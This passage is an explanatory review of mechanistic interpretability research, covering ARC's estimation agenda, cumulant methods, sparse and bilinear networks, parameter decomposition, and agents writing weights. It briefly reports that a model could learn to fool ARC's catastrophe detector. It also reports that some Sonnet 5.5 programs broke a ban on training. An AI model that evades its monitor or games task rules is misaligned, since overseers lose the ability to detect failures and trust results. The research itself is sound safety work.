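For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the bound is informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to prove anything about the whole model. Much of the error within a layer arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of a neuron's total input from features. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60 per cent and barely worsened the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations.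 This makes it easier to prove things about the explanation, but the remaining errors are still too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

Other recent work proves that an explanation agrees with a network for all inputs in some region, instead of bounding accuracy over a whole task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for circuits in image models, using automatic verification software. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies simpler networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of language models. Some reconstruct the residual stream from a small number of features, and others imitate an MLP. For GPT-2, the paper examines how far a stand-in could differ from the original when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms.

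Their method bounds the largest difference from below and above to distinguish a bad explanation from a loose proof. A search for damaging inputs gives the lower bound, and verification gives the upper bound. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the stand-ins are less faithful there, and looseness in the verification can't explain the whole increase.

Retraining the stand-in for layer 6 to do well on such regions cut the proved limit by about 90 per cent and left fewer features active at a time. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after a rewording. Part of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21 per cent of cases when Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym. The verification also covers only one layer at a time, because current verifiers can't follow a region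 of inputs through the full model.

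## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights without running it

A proof has to allow for the case where random errors all have the same sign, which is why the bounds from compact proofs can be so pessimistic. If certainty isn't required, it is natural to assume that the signs are unrelated, so that most of the errors cancel.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed making such reasoning systematic in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Under this presumption, an estimator treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revises its estimate. A new argument can therefore overturn an earlier estimate, which can't happen to a valid proof.

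For example, suppose we toss three fair coins, a, b and c. One gate outputs 1 if a and b are both heads, another outputs 1 if a and c are both heads, and a circuit outputs 1 if both gates do. Each gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so presuming that the gates are independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the circuit. If someone points out that both gates use coin a, the estimate rises to 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three coins are heads.

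The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights because sampling is a poor way to study rare failures. In an example from its *Competing with sampling* (2025), an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million. This shortcut depends on knowing how the conditions are related. If two of them always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

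### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only the loose idea that an estimate should rest on a reason for the network's average output and not just on sample outputs.

Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple argument gives 0 as an estimate of its average output. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who had drawn those inputs at random would conclude that the average is close to 1. In ARC's view, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has computed only those 100 outputs and has no structural argument that the others are also 1. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator may answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

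ARC's suggested rough test is whether a method avoids all random and pseudorandom sampling, though ARC says this isn't entirely correct. A method can still run the network, as in the example, as long as its estimate doesn't rely on the inputs it checked being representative of the rest.

The explanation also doesn't have to make sense to a person, because a program uses it. It can be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible. An explanation is good here if it lets a program predict the network's behaviour with little computation, which is a big change from judging a description by how much shorter it is than the network.

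### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The matching sampling principle states that every architecture M has an estimator G with the following property. For all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

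- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the time for 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

In ARC's first version of the principle, the explanation π, also called advice, could state the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. To prevent this, the final version splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to give the average over x for a randomly drawn context, and its error is averaged over contexts. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, far too many for the advice to list an answer for each.

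The case for the principle rests on an intuition about where surprising averages come from. Imagine a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, when a simple calculation predicts 50 per cent. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that some gates share inputs, as the two gates shared coin a. If the advice includes this fact, the estimator can correct its calculation without any runs. Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. That percentage has no further explanation, but if the advice identifies the ten bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 settings.

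The second case also shows why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. With time for 512 runs, the estimator could check half the settings and count the other half as evenly split. Its squared error would be about a quarter of that from 512 random runs, a modest improvement. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, because they contain more structure.

ARC also made a stronger conjecture, since disproved, that some mechanistic estimator always keeps its cumulative squared error finite, which would make it faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so its cumulative squared error is infinite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several problems where estimators with finite cumulative error exist,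 along with a counterexample to the general claim. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which requires a mechanistic estimator only to match sampling, remains open.

Even a tie would be remarkable, because it would mean, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of their strategies.

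The principle as stated also requires only that good advice exist, even if nobody can find it. ARC addresses this with a second version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that follows the training run, builds up the advice as the network acquires structure, and takes at most a constant factor more time than the training. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

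The estimator does not have to check that the advice is true in either version. This is a major difference from compact proofs, whose purpose is to be checked. ARC's reason is that training might try many candidate weights and keep an unlucky set whose average is far from what its structure suggests. An explaining algorithm that watched the search could report this but couldn't give short evidence for it. Requiring the estimator to verify the advice would mean multiplying its allowed time by the number of parameters. The accuracy guarantee is therefore an average over possible training runs and depends on having watched the run, so it would not help someone who has only the finished weights.

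### Cumulants, worked through

The method that ARC has developed furthest works with cumulants, which are summary statistics of random quantities. The first-order cumulant of X is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. In general, a cumulant measures what a group of quantities do together that its smaller subgroups don't account for. For two quantities,

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

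and for three,

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The joint cumulant of a group of variables is zero if the group splits into parts that are independent of each other. Setting an unknown joint cumulant to zero is therefore a numerical form of the presumption of independence. All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they also measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

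Cumulant propagation carries these statistics through a network one layer at a time, up to some maximum order K:

1. Start with the inputs. If they are independent standard Gaussians, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weights. This step is exact. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and a cumulant of order k picks up k weights, one for each member of the group.
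3. Pass them through the nonlinear function. This step is approximate. The method expands the function in Hermite polynomials, a series suited to Gaussian inputs, and keeps enough terms to calculate the new cumulants up to order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the means at the end.

A chain of two neurons shows what the third step gets wrong. Let x be a standard Gaussian and let h = ReLU(x). Half the time h is 0. Its mean is 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and the mean of h² is 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The mean of h³ is 0.798, which gives a third cumulant of

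0.798 − 3 × 0.399 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.399³ = 0.326.

Suppose a second ReLU neuron takes h as its input with a weight of 1. Since h is never negative, the second neuron outputs h unchanged, and its true mean is also 0.399.

With K = 2, the method knows only the mean and variance of h and treats it as Gaussian. A Gaussian with this mean μ and standard deviation σ would be negative about a quarter of the time, and replacing those values with 0 raises the average. The formula for the mean of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian is

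μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. With μ = 0.399 and σ = 0.584, this comes to 0.485, which is 0.086 too high. With K = 3 there is another term,

−κ₃ μ φ(μ/σ) / (6σ³) = −0.034,

and the estimate falls to 0.450, with an error of 0.051.

The errors are large because h is far from Gaussian. The method works best for wide networks, where each neuron adds up many such outputs and the sum is much closer to Gaussian. If a neuron receives 256 independent copies of h, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1, the means and third cumulants cancel, and the fourth cumulant changes the Gaussian answer by only about 0.04 per cent.

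Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, found that this simple version is still not accurate enough. The difficulty comes from groups in which the same neuron appears more than once. If two neurons receive Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + …

For two different neurons in a random network of width 256, c is typically around 1/16, and the first term alone is within 2 per cent of the right answer. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, for which c = 1. The first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, an error of 27 per cent that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, and for odd K they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. With these changes,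 the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ at large widths n, whereas before it had stopped improving with width.

### The result for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues applied the improved method to MLPs with random weights. Each estimate is for one network with known weights, not an average over random networks. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²), where n is the width, while sampling takes O(n²/ε²). This speedup relies on storing the cumulant tables in factored form, and it applies only when the required squared error is at most of order 1/n². The proof also assumes polynomial activation functions, although the experiments used ReLU.

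The estimates were checked by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. They sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

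The results for rare events are the most directly relevant to ARC's plans. Wu and colleagues changed the last step to output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a small probability. Their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many samples, an event with a probability well below 1 in 5,695 will usually not appear, and sampling is then worse than guessing zero. The mechanistic estimates had a typical relative error below 30 per cent even for probabilities around 1 in 570,000.

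The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them in place of a loss measured on examples. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). It is also not known whether mechanistic methods can match sampling when a random network is narrow, or when its depth grows along with its width.

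ARC has also matched sampling on some random problems outside neural networks. One is to find the probability that a random direction lies on the positive side of each of k random planes. This probability depends on the angles between the planes. It is 1/2ᵏ if they are all at right angles to each other, but for two planes whose perpendiculars are 60 degrees apart, it is 1/3 instead of 1/4. ARC's method adds one plane at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region so far. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to counting the solutions of random logic puzzles and calculating the permanents of random matrices. These problems have no learned parameters, so they don't require advice.

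### A contest on deeper networks

Depth was the obvious weakness, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked with AIcrowd, a company that runs such competitions, to organise a public contest to address it. Contestants wrote programs that estimate the average activations of random MLPs within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

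The first main phase, which used networks with 32 layers of width 256, did not support that expectation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, and that the fourth-order method ran out of memory. One surveyed entry traced the problem to errors in the estimated means, which accumulate because they pass from layer to layer without shrinking. Another reported that several contestants had given the third-cumulant term the wrong sign and concluded that the term made their estimates worse. With the correct minus sign, it improved the final step about tenfold. The survey doesn't cover the methods at the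 top of the leaderboard because the leading teams had published nothing.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of width 1,024, to help cumulant methods. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) describes a third-order method that ranked around tenth at the time and scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on a measure that combines error with computation. ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation at this size, so most of the work went into reducing that requirement.

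504aldo's estimator doesn't sample inputs, but one of its improvements relies on an empirical pattern, so the estimate isn't purely deductive. Part of the fourth-order information turned out to be nearly proportional to the covariances between neurons, with one constant per layer. Using this pattern instead of a calculation that takes much more compute roughly halved the squared error. 504aldo fitted the constants on eight example networks and doesn't know why the pattern holds.

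Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. ARC and AIcrowd had apparently not announced the final results by early December, so it isn't yet clear whether the winning method is mechanistic.

### Why training makes estimation harder

The random networks in the main experiment have about 328,000 weights, while the smallest trained network that ARC could not explain has 432. Size is therefore not the main obstacle. When weights are random, it is safe to assume that high-order cumulants are small, but training can make particular ones large.

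A method that tracks only means and covariances can miss a relation among three signals. Let x and y be independent signals, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let z = xy. Any two of the three signals are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as for three unrelated signals. The product xyz is always 1, because it equals (xy)², but a method that stops at second order would predict that it averages 0. Only the third-order cumulant κ(x, y, z) contains this information. Training a network on a task that depends on whether a group of signals contains an even or odd number of −1s could produce such a relation among ten or twenty neurons.

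Tracking every cumulant up to that order is infeasible, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes giving the estimator advice that specifies which high-order cumulants to track, and updating this advice slightly after each training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and updating the advice would be the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

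ARC's first attempt at a trained network used a deliberately simple one, with one very wide hidden layer of random weights and training that adjusts only the second layer. Even here, ordinary cumulant propagation can fail, because for some second-layer weights the low-order cumulants are not the largest.

The alternative starts from the total signal that reaches the output neuron, which is close to a high-degree polynomial in the network's inputs. Its Hermite coefficients of degree 1 form a list, those of degree 2 a square table, those of degree 3 a cube, and so on. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the required accuracy, all the tables that matter fit into the advice, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside the second layer. The signal's cumulants are infinite sums of products of these tables. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, an algorithm has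 enough time to approximate the sums by brute force. For more moderate sizes, ARC was still looking for an efficient method in 2025, and Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as a key open challenge in 2026.

A more general idea is to describe the weights as a typical draw from a structured random distribution. At the start of training, the weights are a typical draw from a plain Gaussian. After training they no longer are, but they may be a typical draw from some other distribution that combines structure with randomness. The advice would describe that distribution, and the estimator would treat everything the description leaves unspecified as random.

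Gromov's formula for modular addition already has this form because it fixes the pattern of each neuron's weights and leaves two phases random. That pattern comes from a group symmetry, but the idea doesn't require one. A recipe could specify any regularity, and the random remainder would be structureless noise in a precise sense. This approach also avoids the worst-case assumptions that ruined the compact proofs, because the estimator may presume that the random part is independent of everything else.

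ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to some of its own weights. The weights could look random even though the function's output has a simple pattern that matters for everything the network does next. The advice would then have to describe the output instead of the weights. This example is artificial, but it shows that a good description of a network's weights is not always a good description of its computation.

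### What is still missing

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how the parts of ARC's research should eventually fit together. A program would monitor training to detect structure as the network acquires it and turn that structure into advice. An estimator would use the advice to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and training would then reduce that probability. In principle this could work even if no sampled input had ever caused a failure.

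So far, the estimators work only for random networks that are wide and fairly shallow, and the advice for trained networks is still an idea. Recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, are probably harder even with random weights, because the reuse can by chance create structure that would be very unlikely in an MLP. ARC thinks solving the random case could be a large step towards its general principle.

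The plan also requires a description of the inputs. Cumulant propagation starts from the statistics of a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, but for text there are only examples. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who started from cumulants of real data, including handwritten digits, and trained small networks from them, but went only to second order. Language would presumably need higher orders, since the meaning of a sentence depends on more than pairs of words.

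Even a perfect estimator's usefulness would depend on how well failure is defined. In the simplest plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another AI system, the catastrophe detector, decides which outputs count as catastrophic. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. The estimated probability of a detected catastrophe would then be low even if actual catastrophes were likely.

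David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has published a series of posts on obstacles to its agenda. Winer responds that the posts don't cover much of what ARC now considers central, because it came later. The result on random networks did come later, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can find explanations for trained networks, let alone in roughly the time that training takes, as the "train and explain" version of the principle requires. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the agenda an ambitious bet but is excited about its chances.

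## Networks built or decomposed to make exact description easier

While ARC looks for ways to track the structure that training creates, other researchers try to make that structure simpler. Some train transformers with almost every weight set to zero, or use nonlinear layers whose formulas can be multiplied out. Others split an ordinary network's weights into simple pieces, or have AI agents write the weights directly. Some of these methods describe a changed network exactly, while others describe the original network approximately.

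### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) network, each neuron has thousands of connections and usually takes part in many unrelated computations. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage superposition by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

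The models learned to predict Python code. To test how easy the models were to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. A circuit passed if its loss was at most 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

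One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has nine connections and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
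2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to decide where to attend. The final position always sends the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the recorded type to the final position, where its sign determines which closing mark gets the higher score.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the task uses. The circuit still works when everything else is frozen at its average, and the model fails without it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of freezing is an imperfect test. Some of the circuit's parts are also used elsewhere in the training data, so the description is near-exact for this task but doesn't cover everything these neurons do.

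Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets across all the text so far, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. Because the average depends on the length of the text, two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would classify long nested lists as flat, and a flat list as nested if an earlier comment contained unmatched brackets. Both predictions were correct, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than a fit to the examples used to find it.

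Gao and colleagues explained the circuits for three of the 20 tasks, spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

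Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

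A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether single weights have explanations of their own. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did in two sparse models, one trained on code and the other on simple stories. The same was not true of dense models.

### Layers that multiply out

The ordinary MLPs in sparse transformers still block the path expansion, but bilinear layers don't. Each neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, with no other nonlinearity. Gromov's squaring neurons are the special case in which the two sums are the same.

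*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) uses this property to analyse a layer from its weights alone. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. One neuron multiplies 2x₁ by x₁ + x₂, the other multiplies 2x₂ by x₂, and the output y is their sum:

y = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

We can store these coefficients in a symmetric table Q, with 2 in both diagonal entries and half the coefficient of x₁x₂, which is 1, in the other two. Then y = xᵀQx. The modes of Q are the patterns (1, 1)/√2, with strength 3, and (1, −1)/√2, with strength 1. In terms of these modes,

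y = 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² + 0.5(x₁ − x₂)².

The output therefore depends mostly on the sum of the two inputs, which isn't obvious from either neuron. Keeping only the stronger mode gives a near-exact description with a known error. This description correctly gives 6 for the inputs (1, 1), but gives 0 instead of 2 for (1, −1).

A real layer has many outputs, each with its own table, and together the tables form a three-dimensional array, or tensor. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) picks a meaningful direction in the output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular token, and finds the modes of the corresponding table. The full set of modes reproduces the table exactly, and the method requires no symmetry in the task. Keeping only the strongest modes gives the best approximation possible with that number of modes.

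As with deep linear networks, this description is short only if a few modes dominate. A bilinear layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 3,072 neurons has about 7 million weights, but its tensor has 227 million distinct entries. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that weight decay and added noise during training made the modes easier to interpret.

Depth also makes exact description harder, because two stacked layers produce products of four inputs and three layers produce products of eight. To avoid expanding all of these products, the same paper proposes chaining the decompositions from layer to layer in deep networks made only of MLPs. A transformer with bilinear layers would still have the softmax in its attention heads.

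### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each piece detects one input pattern v and writes one output pattern u, and Δ is whatever the pieces miss. The pieces resemble the modes of a singular value decomposition, but their patterns don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Any matrix can be split like this in countless ways. The method looks for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces.

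Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this into a training procedure. A small extra network predicts the importance g of each piece for each input, from 0 to 1. The procedure then multiplies the piece by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while a piece with importance 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full. Training minimises a weighted sum of three kinds of loss:

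- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.
- **Reconstruction:** the difference between the original network's output and its output with the randomly weakened pieces. The method measures this with every layer weakened at once, and again with one layer at a time.
- **Minimality:** the sum of gᵖ over all the pieces, for some positive power p, which pushes importance towards zero.

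Weakening the pieces by random amounts keeps pieces whose effects cancel from being mistaken for unimportant ones. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would discard them. The random test shows that both are in use because weakening them by different amounts changes the output, by as much as 5 if only one is removed.

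The authors tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five features into two numbers and then recovers them. Given 20 pieces, the method used five, one for each feature, and shrank the rest to almost nothing. The five pieces matched the network's weights in direction, and in length to within about 1 per cent.

The result can depend strongly on the settings, as in a harder case where a network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). The method found 100 pieces in the input weights, one for each function, and treated the output weights as a single block. An earlier method had split the output weights into about 100 pieces as well, and the authors had been unsure which answer was right. They now think the earlier result came from a badly chosen setting. The new method also splits the block if the penalty on importance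 is too strong, and in a language model there is no known right answer to check the setting against.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They kept the random masks (the numbers that multiply the pieces) and added adversarial masks, optimized by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. They also reduced the penalty on Δ to a minor term and added a penalty on how often each piece is used.

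That last penalty favors using separate pieces for unrelated jobs. For a piece with importance 1 on n tokens, the penalty is n log₂(1 + n), up to a constant factor. If one piece does two jobs on 100 tokens each, the penalty is 200 log₂ 201, or about 1,530. Using a separate piece for each job lowers the total to 2 × 100 log₂ 101, or about 1,330.

The method divided the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token requires 205. Pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads. For example, one pair detects "it" with a verb such as "is". A single head may therefore be the wrong unit for explaining what attention does.

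The remainder depends on which pieces we keep:

| What runs | Loss | Training compute needed to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability. The last column compares each version with earlier stages of the original model's training. The version with only the necessary pieces is no better than the original was after 12 per cent of its training, so the missing part is small in terms of loss but accounts for most of the training.

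Adversarial masks do far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the two models' predictions differed by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 160 steps they differed by 25, so the outputs had little in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Still, the claim that the unneeded pieces don't matter is true only for typical combinations, not the worst ones, much like the claim about noise in the compact proofs.

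The decomposition gives a much shorter description of the network's computation on a single token, but not of the whole network. Each piece takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix or 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The 10,000 pieces for the whole network therefore take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices, while the 205 pieces for a single token take less than a million.

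### Weights written by AI agents

One can start with an explanation and write a network to match it, instead of explaining a network that has already been trained. ARC did this by hand for some of its small networks. In November 2026, two papers tested whether AI agents can write networks this way and whether they can read the weights of trained networks.

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, 13 algorithmic tasks and four language tasks. For each task, Claude wrote a program that sets a transformer's weights, saw the transformer's accuracy, and revised the program about 40 times. The rules prohibited any kind of training. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on algorithmic tasks ended with a network that got all 2,000 new examples right. The smallest perfectly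 accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters.

One task is to reverse the order of three words, turning "cat_dog_pig" into "pig_dog_cat". The network has one attention head and no MLP. When it writes character number i, counting from 0, the head copies the character at position

9 + i − 8⌊i/4⌋,

where ⌊i/4⌋ is i/4 rounded down. For i = 0 this is position 9, the "p" of "pig"; for i = 4 it is position 5, the "d" of "dog"; and for i = 8 it is position 1, the "c" of "cat". The head selects the position exactly because it takes the single highest score instead of using a softmax. This closed form covers every possible choice of letters.

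The network for multiplying five-digit numbers has two attention layers and uses a softmax. It works the same way on shorter numbers, such as 12 × 34. At the digit 3, a head in the first layer gives the 1 in 12 a score of log 30 and the 2 a score of log 3. The softmax's exponentials turn these scores into weights of 30 and 3, so the head adds up 30 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 36. The softmax also divides by the sum of all the weights, including a weight of about 10¹⁷ on the multiplication sign, which adds nothing to the head's total. This weight is so much larger than the others that the divisor is almost exactly constant, and the network then cancels it.

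The digit 4 gives 48 in the same way, and the second layer combines the two as 36 × 10 + 48 = 408. The network writes the answer one digit at a time, each time subtracting what it has already written. The method needs 64-bit arithmetic and fails with 32-bit numbers, so it is exact only up to a very small rounding error.

To test whether people could understand these networks, Mehta and colleagues had Claude describe each one in at most 200 words, then asked a new session to rebuild it from that description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were perfectly accurate. Networks that Claude wrote without a description were too, so size is more informative than accuracy. The rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, compared with 2,043 times as many for those written without a description.

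Writing weights by hand was much harder for the language tasks. The best network for classifying sentences as positive or negative uses 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule for negation. Accuracy at sorting questions into six categories was 87.3 per cent. The networks for recognising paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer. The language networks had about 190,000 parameters, so writing weights by hand gave short descriptions only when a short algorithm was already known.

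Mehta and colleagues checked whether programs obeyed the ban on training by rerunning each one with altered task data to see if the weights changed. None of Opus 5.5's 1,334 programs failed the test, but 31 couldn't be checked. For Sonnet 5.5, a less capable Claude model, 215 of 1,341 programs couldn't be checked and 84 produced weights that depended on the data. The researchers excluded the runs that broke the rules.

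### Reading attention heads from weights

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to interpret, repair and write them. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated their eight experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and added two more. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and included ten untrained networks as controls, all of which Claude recognised as untrained.

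The experiment most relevant to mechanistic description used three small transformers that predict text one character at a time. Kundu trained them on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, then removed the parts that connect the network to characters. Claude could do any calculation on the remaining 7.1 million weights but could not run the network. It had to name the training language and find the copying (induction) heads and the heads that attend to the previous character.

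Kundu determined which heads copy by running the complete models on random text repeated twice. Each model had one clear copying head out of 24. Claude included it in all 15 attempts, and every head it named copied more strongly than every head it left out. But it often named too many, usually listing four heads instead of one for the Python model. The average F1 score, which penalises both missing heads and wrong ones, was 0.70 out of 1.

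The score for previous-character heads was 0.78. Claude missed the strongest one in the Python model because it assumed such heads must be in the first layer. Without being told how, Claude multiplied out the QK and OV circuits and measured how heads in different layers combine, much as Elhage and colleagues did.

Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so it was right only in the five attempts on the English model. Astra had named the language correctly in all six of its attempts and listed the copying heads exactly. Claude had measured an unusually large set of characters in the Python model but explained this away. Claude's claims about circuits therefore deserve more trust than its claims about training data.

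In another experiment, Claude had to identify which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, agrees with whatever the user suggests. Working from the weights alone, Claude was right in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all its four. Claude may have had an easier task, since Kundu supplied the model's vocabulary and embeddings.

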